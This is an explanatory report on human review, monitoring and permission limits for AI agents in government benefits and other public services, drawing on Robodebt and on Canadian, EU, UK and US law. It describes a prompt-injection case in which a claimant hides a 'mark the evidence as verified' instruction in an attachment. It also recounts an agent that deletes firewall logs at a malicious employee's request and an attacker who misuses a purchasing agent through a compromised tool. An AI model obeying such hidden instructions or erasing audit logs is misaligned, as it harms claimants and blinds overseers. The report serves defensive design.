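# Human review, monitoring and permission limits for AI agents in government systems

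## AI agents in government and the three safeguards

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through other software. The chatbots and drafting tools that many public bodies already use produce text, which a person can act on or ignore. An agent can also update a record, send a letter or trigger a payment. These are state-changing actions, meaning they alter something outside the agent. A mistake in one can affect a citizen's file or bank account before any official has checked the action.

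Public bodies have three main safeguards against mistakes by AI agents. In human review, a person approves each action before it takes effect. Monitoring means recording and watching what the agent does, so that staff can notice a wrong action, stop it and reconstruct what happened. Permission limits prevent the agent from taking certain actions at all. Review takes staff time, monitoring lets some errors happen before staff can respond, and permission limits make the agent less useful. Agencies have to decide which safeguard or combination is enough for each possible consequence, and a misfiled letter may need different safeguards from a stopped benefit payment.

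### How agents differ from chatbots and older automation

The British government added a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, to its GOV.UK app in May 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, it uses official guidance to answer plain-language questions. A wrong answer can mislead someone, but that person still has to fill in the form. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes generative AI, which may describe a course of action, from agentic AI, which can attempt it.

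MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that in November 2026 Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology office, described using an AI agent to pursue her own tax refund. She had already spent months searching the District of Columbia's website and submitting requests to recover wrongly withheld taxes. The agent found that the city needed a utility bill to prove her residence, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up with the city by phone. She did not yet know whether the money would arrive, so her account illustrates what an agent does but isn't evidence that agents do it reliably.

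Government offices have long automated decisions with rules that programmers write out in full: if declared income exceeds the threshold, refuse; otherwise go on to the next test. The same input always gives the same result, and an auditor can read the rule. An agent instead starts from a goal and chooses the steps itself. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its guidance on agentic AI, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent takes in data from authorised sources, evaluates them against its goals and constraints, acts through approved tools and uses the outcome in the next round. Each step depends on the result of the last, and the language model usually generates text with an element of chance, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a fixed rule. Agents also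 change the work of building these services. *Actions, skills and modes*, Kowalczyk's account of experiments with the GOV.UK Chat team, describes designing an agent that makes its own decisions as designing constraints.

An agent also reads material written outside the office, such as letters, attachments and web pages. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in such material to make the agent act against its user's wishes. For example, a claimant might hide an instruction in an attachment, in white type on a white page, for any AI system to mark the evidence as verified. A rule-based program would only store that instruction as data. A language model processes both the official's request and the attachment as text, and it can follow the claimant's instruction instead of the official's.

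A Government of Canada guide advises staff to have agents treat outside text as data to analyse, never as instructions to follow. The advice is sound, but it is hard to guarantee that a model will follow it. In an illustrative case from the guide, the designers also limit what a misled agent could do. The agent has read-only access and can take only a few actions, such as adding a tag or creating an alert, and external sharing is off by default.

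### One action from start to finish

The rest of this report uses an invented example of an agent in a public benefits office. The agent reads claimants' letters and works on their cases. It can look up files, update records, send letters, and start, change or stop payments.

Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's summary of guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, lists the parts of such an agent: a language model, incoming data, tools, permissions, outside data sources, a memory and an output stream. The agent uses these parts in a fixed order. Suppose a claimant writes that her monthly rent has risen from 600 to 650 and encloses the new tenancy agreement.

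1. Instruction. A caseworker tells the agent to process the day's letters about changed circumstances. The agent receives this goal together with the letter and whatever background its designers supply, such as the office's rules on housing costs.
2. Plan. The model sets out steps: compare the letter with the agreement, correct the rent in the claimant's record, recalculate the award, write to her. So far this is only text.
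3. Tool call. The model produces a structured request that names a tool ("update record"), the claimant's number, the field and the new amount. Ordinary software around the model passes the request to the benefits system. A tool is any outside capability that the agent may use, a search function as much as a payment system, and a tool call is one request to it. Reading a file is a tool call too, though it changes nothing.
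4. Authority check. The benefits system looks up the identity under which the request arrived and what that identity may do, and then accepts or refuses.
5. Execution. The new figure replaces the old one, and the next payment changes with it.
6. Log entry. The software stores what the agent requested, when, with what result and on whose approval.

The outcome goes back to the model, which chooses its next step, perhaps the letter to the claimant.

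Permission limits determine what the agent can attempt. They apply at the tool call, because the agency chooses which tools to connect, and again at the authority check, where the receiving system rejects anything that exceeds the agent's rights. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should get only the access its task needs. The Government of Canada accordingly recommends read-only access by default, with the ability to send, update or publish added only for the step that requires it. An agent's access also depends heavily on whose identity it uses. Gleason pointed out that an agent with a user's login can have the same access as the user, even if the user wants only a few tasks done. With a caseworker's login, the benefits agent could do whatever that caseworker can do for every claimant on her list, even though its task involved only one rent figure.

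In human review, commonly called "human in the loop", the software holds a requested action until a person has approved or corrected it. Under the Canadian guide, an agent's design should include this step whenever an action changes a system's state, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. The Digital Transformation Agency gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of sensitive actions that need approval in advance.

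Monitoring can happen while an agent acts or afterwards. Someone may supervise in real time with the power to pause or override the agent, which is called "human on the loop", or staff may audit samples later. The Australian agency classifies later auditing as "human out of the loop", but it is still monitoring. Both forms depend on a technical property that engineers call observability, which in practice begins with the log. The Government of Canada wants the log kept in a system that the agent cannot change, with the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of values passed recorded for each tool call. In FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, Jason Truppi, a retired FBI cyber agent who founded the vendor ForceMetrics, proposes a useful test, which is whether anyone can reconstruct what data the system touched and which permissions allowed it.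 He believes that most agencies cannot answer consistently, but he offers no survey to support this, and his business gives him a stake in the matter.

The safeguards fail in different ways, so the choice among them matters. Suppose the model misreads a rent of 650 as 950. Permission to update rent figures covers both amounts, so a permission limit would stop the error only if it capped the size of a change. A reviewer would catch the error if she opened the tenancy agreement, but might well miss it if the screen showed her only the proposed figure. A later audit might find it, perhaps after two or three wrong payments.

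Which tool calls change something can also be hard to tell. In another illustrative case in the Canadian guide, an agent drafts replies to the public and routes their cases. Its designers intend it only to draft, but the ticketing system can mark a case as closed when certain reply or routing actions occur. During a surge in demand, the agent begins to trigger closures, and some people get incomplete service. The guide then describes the same case with good preparation. The agent cannot send final replies or change a case's status, any attempt to close a case pauses the agent and alerts the team, and staff have rehearsed how to reopen cases. Some cases still close because the permission limit does not cover a side effect of the ticketing system, but the alert and the reopening procedure allow staff to correct this.

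### Four levels of autonomy

Agents vary in how much they do before a person becomes involved. The Government of Canada distinguishes four levels and illustrates them with the example of scheduling a meeting.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests available times | Chooses a time and sends the invitations |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation | Approves the draft |
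| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting from a general instruction, using delegated permissions, and logs its actions | Gives the instruction and receives a notice afterwards |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes in people's availability and proposes or carries out rescheduling within set constraints | Deals with the exceptions that the system passes on |

The biggest change is from level 2 to level 3, where a person monitors the agent's actions afterwards instead of reviewing them beforehand. Permission limits then matter more because they are the only safeguard that applies before the agent acts. An agency can put the same agent on different levels for different actions, so it makes more sense to choose safeguards for each action than for the agent as a whole. For example, the benefits agent could correct a misspelt street name at level 3 but only propose stopping a payment,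 at level 2.

The meeting example is a limited guide to public services because a mistake only means that three colleagues meet at a bad time. The levels measure how freely the software acts, but not how much harm a mistake could do, so a label such as "level 3" is not enough to establish whether an arrangement is safe.

### What public bodies were doing in late 2026

Diia, Ukraine's state mobile app and web portal for public services, added an AI agent to the app on 14 May 2026. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) lists three functions: residence records for adults, residence records for children, and payment of traffic fines. Koval, the deputy minister of digital transformation, adds in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* that an assistant on the portal generates income certificates. Interfax-Ukraine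 reported in *Понад 1 млн українців вже скористалися ШІ-агентом у застосунку "Дія"* (2026) that the agent had more than one million users by 22 May, and the ministry claims three million for the first month. These are the ministry's own counts of use, and they don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes.

The Ukrainian design also has the person affected by an action confirm it. At launch, the broadcaster Channel 24's *ДіяAI меняет формат общения с государством* described an open beta test in which the agent tells users about a fine and gives them a link to pay it themselves. Legally significant documents may require the user's digital signature, according to the article.

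The United Arab Emirates launched four AI agents on 20 May 2026, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. It aims to deliver half of all government services through agentic AI within two years. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) uses the word "run" in its headline, but the tasks in The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) sound closer to assistance: the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax agent improves data checking, and the customer service agent gives staff quicker access to information. Only the description of the technical support agent, which is to manage IT services as well as help the technical teams, plainly suggests direct action. The descriptions do not specify which of the four agents can alter a record without an official's approval.

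The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a pilot for an AI agent that would help employees process potential fraud cases. Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's return integrity work, described it in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. After existing machine-learning models flag an unusual tax return, the agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand the file to an employee, who makes the decision. Clifford gave no date for deployment. On paper this is a strong form of human review because judgement stays with a person throughout, but that person judges a file the agent has assembled. In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), Kerry Thornhill dates Clifford's remarks to 13 November and asks what the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can ask what was left out.

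In August 2025, the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* set out a plan for agents that would fill in forms, book appointments and update the address on a driving licence, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. Early in 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced an assistant for jobseekers, to be developed with the AI company Anthropic, with a pilot expected to begin later that year. The team behind GOV.UK Chat was also looking into simple transactions on the Ukrainian model, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025). Downs's *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?* shows design sketches for such a service. The user can draw up and change a plan freely, then sees what information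 will go to the government and swipes to confirm before anything starts.

Government use of AI agents can lag behind announcements. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reported that Google released a platform for agents in preview on 20 October and that the US Department of Health and Human Services was among the first to try it. About two weeks later, Gleason, who also holds a post in that department, said that its employees had AI models for comparing and analysing documents but lacked agent capabilities.

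The functions in service in Ukraine fit the six cybersecurity agencies' advice to start with lower-risk tasks, which A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises. The volume of work creates pressure to go further. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around seven million drivers, and its technology chief is considering agents that would independently request documents from haulage companies. The article also reports that US officials disagree about removing the person from the process.

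## Rating what each action could cost

Before choosing safeguards for an agent, an agency needs to know how much damage a mistake could do. The invented benefits agent reads files, which changes nothing, and suspends payments, which can leave a family without money for food. A single rating for the whole agent would either make staff approve thousands of harmless steps, if it were based on the most dangerous action, or give suspensions too little protection, if it were an average.

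Rating the underlying AI model makes even less sense, because the same model could draft newsletters in one office and stop pensions in another. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, an agent's access rights directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The agencies therefore advise organisations to classify an agent's actions, and say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

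The office can take the list of actions from a document it should be writing anyway. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is optional for agencies in New South Wales, suggests defining an agent's rights to read, write and delete before a pilot begins. The agent's owner then sorts its actions into those it may take alone, those that need approval and those that only people may take.

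Rating actions one by one can miss the harm they do in combination. Reading a file and sending a letter are each fairly harmless, but together they can disclose one claimant's medical history to another. The six agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences, turning minor errors into major ones. A rater should therefore consider what each action makes possible, given the agent's other tools.

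### Six criteria

The agencies name potential impact, likelihood and reversibility as criteria but do not define them. Their examples of serious errors, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, come from running computer networks. In a benefits office, impact is the harm that a wrong action does to a claimant or to the office. Likelihood is how often the agent gets the action wrong. Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo a wrong action.

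Likelihood is the hardest of these to estimate. The agencies concede that methods for evaluating agents are still immature and capture only part of real working conditions. Attackers can also make errors far more likely, since an agent that accidentally misreads one letter in a thousand might obey a well-written hidden instruction nearly every time. It is safer to leave likelihood out of the severity rating and rate only how bad a wrong action would be, because otherwise an optimistic guess about accuracy can make a dangerous action look safe.

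Public work needs three more criteria. One is the number of people an action can affect per hour. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule might get 20 cases wrong before a colleague notices, while software can get thousands wrong in the same time. The Government of Canada gives mass emails and bulk updates as examples of how an agent's small mistake can escalate.

Another factor is the legal effect on the person. A notice that sets a deadline, asserts a debt or refuses a claim changes what someone owes or may receive, while a clumsy letter is only annoying. Canada grades automated decisions by their impact for legal purposes. These grades are useful for the rating, but they apply only to decisions, and an agent also takes many smaller actions.

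The last criterion is whether anyone would notice an error. A claimant will probably call if a payment fails to arrive, but she may never learn that the agent overlooked a document that would have raised her award. Unnoticed errors can continue for years, so an action that does modest harm per case deserves a higher rating when nobody is in a position to notice the harm.

### Eight actions by the benefits agent

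The table rates each action low, medium or high based on the effect of a single error in a single case. An action is rated low if staff can normally correct an error before it affects the claimant. It is rated medium if an error can waste her time, compromise her privacy or cause a delay without directly cutting off her money. It is rated high if an error can directly deprive her of money she needs.

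| Action | What one error could do | Legal effect | Undoing it | How the error comes to light | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case file | The agent opens a file that its task does not require | None on the claim, but possibly a privacy breach | The file stays as it was | Only through the log | Low |
| Check documents for completeness | A complete application waits as "incomplete", or a gap goes unnoticed | None directly | Staff repeat the check | A delayed claimant may complain, but a missed gap stays hidden | Medium |
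| Draft a letter | A caseworker loses a few minutes | None until someone sends it | Staff delete the draft | The caseworker reads it | Low |
| Send a request for documents | The claimant hunts for papers the office does not need | May start a deadline | A second letter can correct the first | Poorly, because many people simply comply | Medium |
| Update an address | Private letters go to a stranger and the claimant misses notices | Deadlines may pass without her knowledge | Staff correct the record, but cannot recall the letters | Poorly, because the person who would notice no longer gets the letters | Medium |
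| Change bank details | A payment goes to someone else's account | Her entitlement stands, but she has no money | Staff correct the record, but may not recover the payment | On payday | High |
| Recommend a decision | An official refuses a valid claim | None until the official decides | Easy before the decision, slow afterwards | Poorly, if the agent's summary omits the decisive evidence | Medium |
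| Suspend a payment | The claimant cannot pay her rent | Withholds money the law may entitle her to | The office pays the arrears, but cannot undo the consequences | Quickly to her, and to the office once she gets through | High |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Reading should be rated low only while the agent cannot send what it reads outside the office. A wrong address is usually a nuisance, but a letter sent to the old address could endanger a woman hiding from a violent former partner. The office should rate that action high for claimants with protected addresses. Raters need to know which groups an error would harm most. Similarly, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that designers of programmes that check benefit payments document the kinds of vulnerable people a programme may affect and how staff will deal with them.

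The rating for a recommendation depends on what the official does with it. A medium rating is fair as long as she examines the evidence and reaches her own view. The Canadian guide warns that employees under workload pressure can begin to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. If that happens in the benefits office, a recommendation to suspend a payment should get the same rating as the suspension.

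### How small errors add up

A rating for a single error says little about an action that the agent performs thousands of times. A rough estimate of the total harm multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = number of actions × error rate × harm per error

Suppose the agent sends 2,000 requests for documents a week and one in a hundred is wrong. That makes 1,040 wrong requests a year. If one in twenty of the people who receive them misses a deadline and loses a payment as a result, the office has caused 52 lost payments. If the agent also suspends 40 payments a week with the same error rate, it wrongly suspends about 21 a year. On these invented figures, requesting documents, which is rated medium, causes more people to lose a payment than suspending payments, which is rated high.

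The office need not guard letters more closely than suspensions, because the formula adds up harms that are hard to compare. No number of wasted afternoons equals an eviction, and an average can hide a few disastrous cases. It is better to record both the worst outcome for one person and the expected total harm over a year for each action, and to let either raise the rating. At high volume, all four medium actions in the table could become high.

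An average error rate can also mislead, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in every case with the same feature, while human caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. An agent with an average error rate of 1 per cent might make no errors for claimants with steady jobs and constant errors for a small group with irregular hours. Several agents working together don't necessarily correct this. Digital NSW warns that other agents may copy one agent's mistake or accept it without question, so that their agreement looks like confirmation.

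The harm from a repeated mistake depends mostly on how much the agent does before someone stops it. If an agent sends 300 letters an hour and staff take three eight-hour working days to understand the first complaint, 7,200 letters will have gone out. Halving either the speed or the delay halves that number. The six agencies note that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is a reason to include hourly volume in an action's rating.

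### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a high-volume action with severe consequences. It used fixed rules, not an AI agent, so it is not evidence of how often agents make mistakes. But it is among the best-documented cases of harm from automated administration, and an agency today could give an agent the scheme's central task, raising debts against benefit recipients.

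The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview of the scheme in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, and it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look closer. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The department could raise a debt only after an officer had checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

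Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and removed most of this work. Software found the mismatch, and the department sent the recipient a letter telling her to explain it online. If she did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the review period and treated the result as her actual income in each one. If that income was too high for the benefit she had received, the department raised a debt, often adding a 10 per cent penalty.

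Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The software averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so it records A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, although she earned nothing in those fortnights. Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually receives in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. Many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the summary of a judgment approving a first settlement with the victims, the Federal Court of Australia said that the problem should have been obvious.

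The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years covered. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had processed. The department had reason to expect this, because only about 40 per cent of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots. Its letters omitted the compliance division's telephone number to push people towards the website.

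Losing the officers' check mattered because the officers could find out what someone had actually earned. They had the file, the recipient's account and the legal power to question employers. An official who only confirmed the averaged figure on a screen would have caught very few errors.

Federal Court judge Beach (2026) stated in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, his judgment approving a second settlement, that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's overview gives slightly lower figures of A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion written off.

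The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt. Instead, the scheme cost about A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, for a net loss of about A$565 million, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report that the Australian minister Bill Shorten read out. That estimate predates the second settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal costs and administration.

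Many of the errors were visible. By December 2016 newspapers were reporting demonstrably false debts, and tribunal members later set debts aside because averaged income could not prove them. The department corrected individual cases as the tribunal directed but otherwise continued the scheme until November 2019. Other errors were harder to see. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before, and many people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The notices did not explain the calculation, so even people who suspected a mistake struggled to identify it. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and make the underlying rules available to independent experts.

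### Reversibility that exists only on paper

Wrongly suspending a payment can harm a claimant in ways that repayment doesn't undo, even though the suspension looks reversible in a computer system because an office can restart the payment in seconds. Suppose the benefits agent wrongly suspends a payment on Monday, the claimant's rent is due on Friday and the office pays the arrears three weeks later. The office's accounts then balance, but the claimant may still have a late fee, interest on a loan and a landlord who has started eviction proceedings.

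Robodebt's refunds had the same limit. Beach said the suffering was ongoing and that no payment could make up for it. He noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt claim. The second settlement covers relatives and others who developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result of such a death. The money is also slow to arrive. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers administering the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned the method.

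The work of undoing an error can also fall on the person it harmed. Robodebt required people to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. A legal right to have an error corrected is of little use to a claimant who no longer has the evidence needed to prove it.

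Staff can restore an old address only if they know what it was. Under the Canadian guide, agencies should log the actual values in a tool call only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. This protects privacy, but the agent's log may then show that an address changed without showing the previous one. In that case, the benefits system must keep earlier versions of the record.

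A rater should therefore measure reversibility from the claimant's side, by asking how long she goes without what she is owed, who has to discover the error, and what effects remain after the office has corrected its records. When an action can't be fully undone, the Canadian guide suggests previews, approvals and ways to withdraw or adjust the result. It also calls for a legal review to identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate.

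### How raters go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to score what the designers want the agent to do instead of the worst thing its permissions allow. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates, and so has permission to change files almost anywhere on the organisation's computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Someone who had rated the agent's permission to change files, rather than its task of installing updates, would have seen this risk.

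In another of their invented cases, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it introduces the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made each request. The tool would have received a low rating by itself, but it was dangerous because it gave the attacker a way to use the agent's permissions, which no one had checked since the launch.

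The benefits agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it corrects misspelt street names through a general "update record" tool, the same permission may let it change a claimant's address to another city or replace her bank details. The office should then rate the tool as high, even though correcting a spelling seems harmless enough to do without approval. But if raters assume the worst everywhere, almost everything becomes high and the ratings stop being useful. The remedy is to redesign the tool with a narrower permission and rate it again. A tool that can only correct spelling within an existing address is low.

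Raters also overlook side effects in other systems, as with the drafted replies that closed cases in the Canadian example. In the benefits office, marking an application as incomplete might start a countdown that ends in an automatic refusal. The completeness check would then need a high rating, even though the agent only changes a label. Finding such connections takes someone who knows the older systems, and the agent's designers often don't know them. The Canadian guide also recommends reassessing the risks whenever an agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change.

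Finally, a rating can be wrong because the description of the action is wrong. In late 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at the department while they prepared the proposal. It also found that in 2017 another official had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Someone rating Robodebt from the Cabinet proposal would have seen a routine check of declared income, with no new method and no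 legal problem. Raters therefore need to see the working system and the legal advice for themselves.

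## When the law requires a human decision

An agency can match safeguards to severity only where the law leaves it a choice. Some laws require a person to make certain decisions, however accurate the agent is. An official who clicks "approve" without examining the case may not meet that requirement. An agency should therefore check the law before it weighs costs and error rates.

A legal requirement for human involvement can mean three things. Suppose the benefits agent concludes that a claimant's payment should stop. If a person must decide, the payment continues until an official has considered the case and reached her own decision. If a person must be able to intervene, the agent may stop the payment, but an official must be able to reverse the decision or switch the agent off. If a person must hear the appeal, the agent may stop the payment, and the claimant can then ask for a person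 to review the case afresh.

Only a legal duty for a person to make the decision guarantees that someone looks at the case before the claimant loses money. An appeal helps people who know about an error and can still prove it, but many of Robodebt's victims could not prove it.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada ties human involvement in automated decisions to the severity of the system's impact. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must assess the impact of an automated decision system before using it on real cases. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four impact levels.

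| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | People take part at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | The same as level III |

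The table follows the 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records an amendment on 24 June 2025, which aimed to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The proposal for that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the human final decision at levels III and IV and added that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at those levels. It also added that people must take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions at levels I and II. A department still has to check the exact duties in the amended directive, because a proposal can change before adoption.

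The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies even if an official signs off on the decision and the system only summarizes the claimant's file. It also applies to a pilot if its output affects real clients.

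The directive has gaps. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the provinces, which run most social assistance. It also assigns a single level to each system, so the benefits agent's power to suspend payments could put all its decisions at level III, including trivial ones. A department might assess each function separately, but it would then have to keep the functions separate in practice.

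### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit does. Such a decision may be fully automated only if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

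A benefits office will usually need a law that lets it fully automate decisions, because people who depend on the money are hardly free to refuse consent. Some countries have passed such laws. German social security law, for example, allows a fully automated decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Article 22 requires a human to make important decisions by default, but a legislature can lift that requirement.

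Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes such decisions as made "without any human intervention". Read literally, that would let an office avoid Article 22 by having someone press a button. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's local government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that recitals are only indicative. It cites guidelines from European data protection regulators that say human intervention must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. Under these guidelines, the person reviewing a decision should have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data.

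The Dutch regulator published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. An official in the benefits office would then need to see the claimant's letter as well as the agent's summary of it.

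In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. The Court of Justice reasoned that people could otherwise be left unprotected, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would owe them nothing under Article 22.

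The judgment concerned two separate companies, so applying it to an agent and an official in the same office is an inference. But the Court's concern about evasion applies there too, and the regulators' "token gesture" test leads to the same result.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the Act also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to make each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed,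 two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). But the benefits agent very probably would be, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

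Gardhouse and her co-authors also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. Article 22 has applied since 2018, however, so claimants still have some protection despite the postponement.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK version. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026).

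Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the regulators' test into the statute but leaves "meaningful" undefined. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's circumstances or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the standard could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

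The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In most cases, a claimant therefore has a right to human intervention only after the automated decision. Benefits law already allowed computer decisions under the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make the minister's benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

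The rules are tighter for sensitive information such as health data. If a significant decision depends even partly on it, the office needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be required or authorised by law, or necessary for a contract. This matters more for agents than for older software. A program that compares two income figures doesn't process health data, but an agent that reads letters will process claimants' descriptions of the illnesses that made them miss appointments. The office may then be relying on health data without having planned to.

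The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted in 2026 on draft guidance covering what "meaningful" human involvement requires. It cited evidence of inconsistent practice as one reason for the new guidance (ICO, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon expected a statutory code of practice later that year (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026).

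### The United States and Australia

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, including decisions about access to government benefits. Agencies must test these systems, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to fail safely where practicable. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate.

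The memorandum therefore concentrates on intervention and appeal. It does not require a person to make every high-impact decision, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the minimum practices in some circumstances. It replaced a 2024 memorandum and can itself be replaced, so an agency needs to check that it is still in force before relying on its terms.

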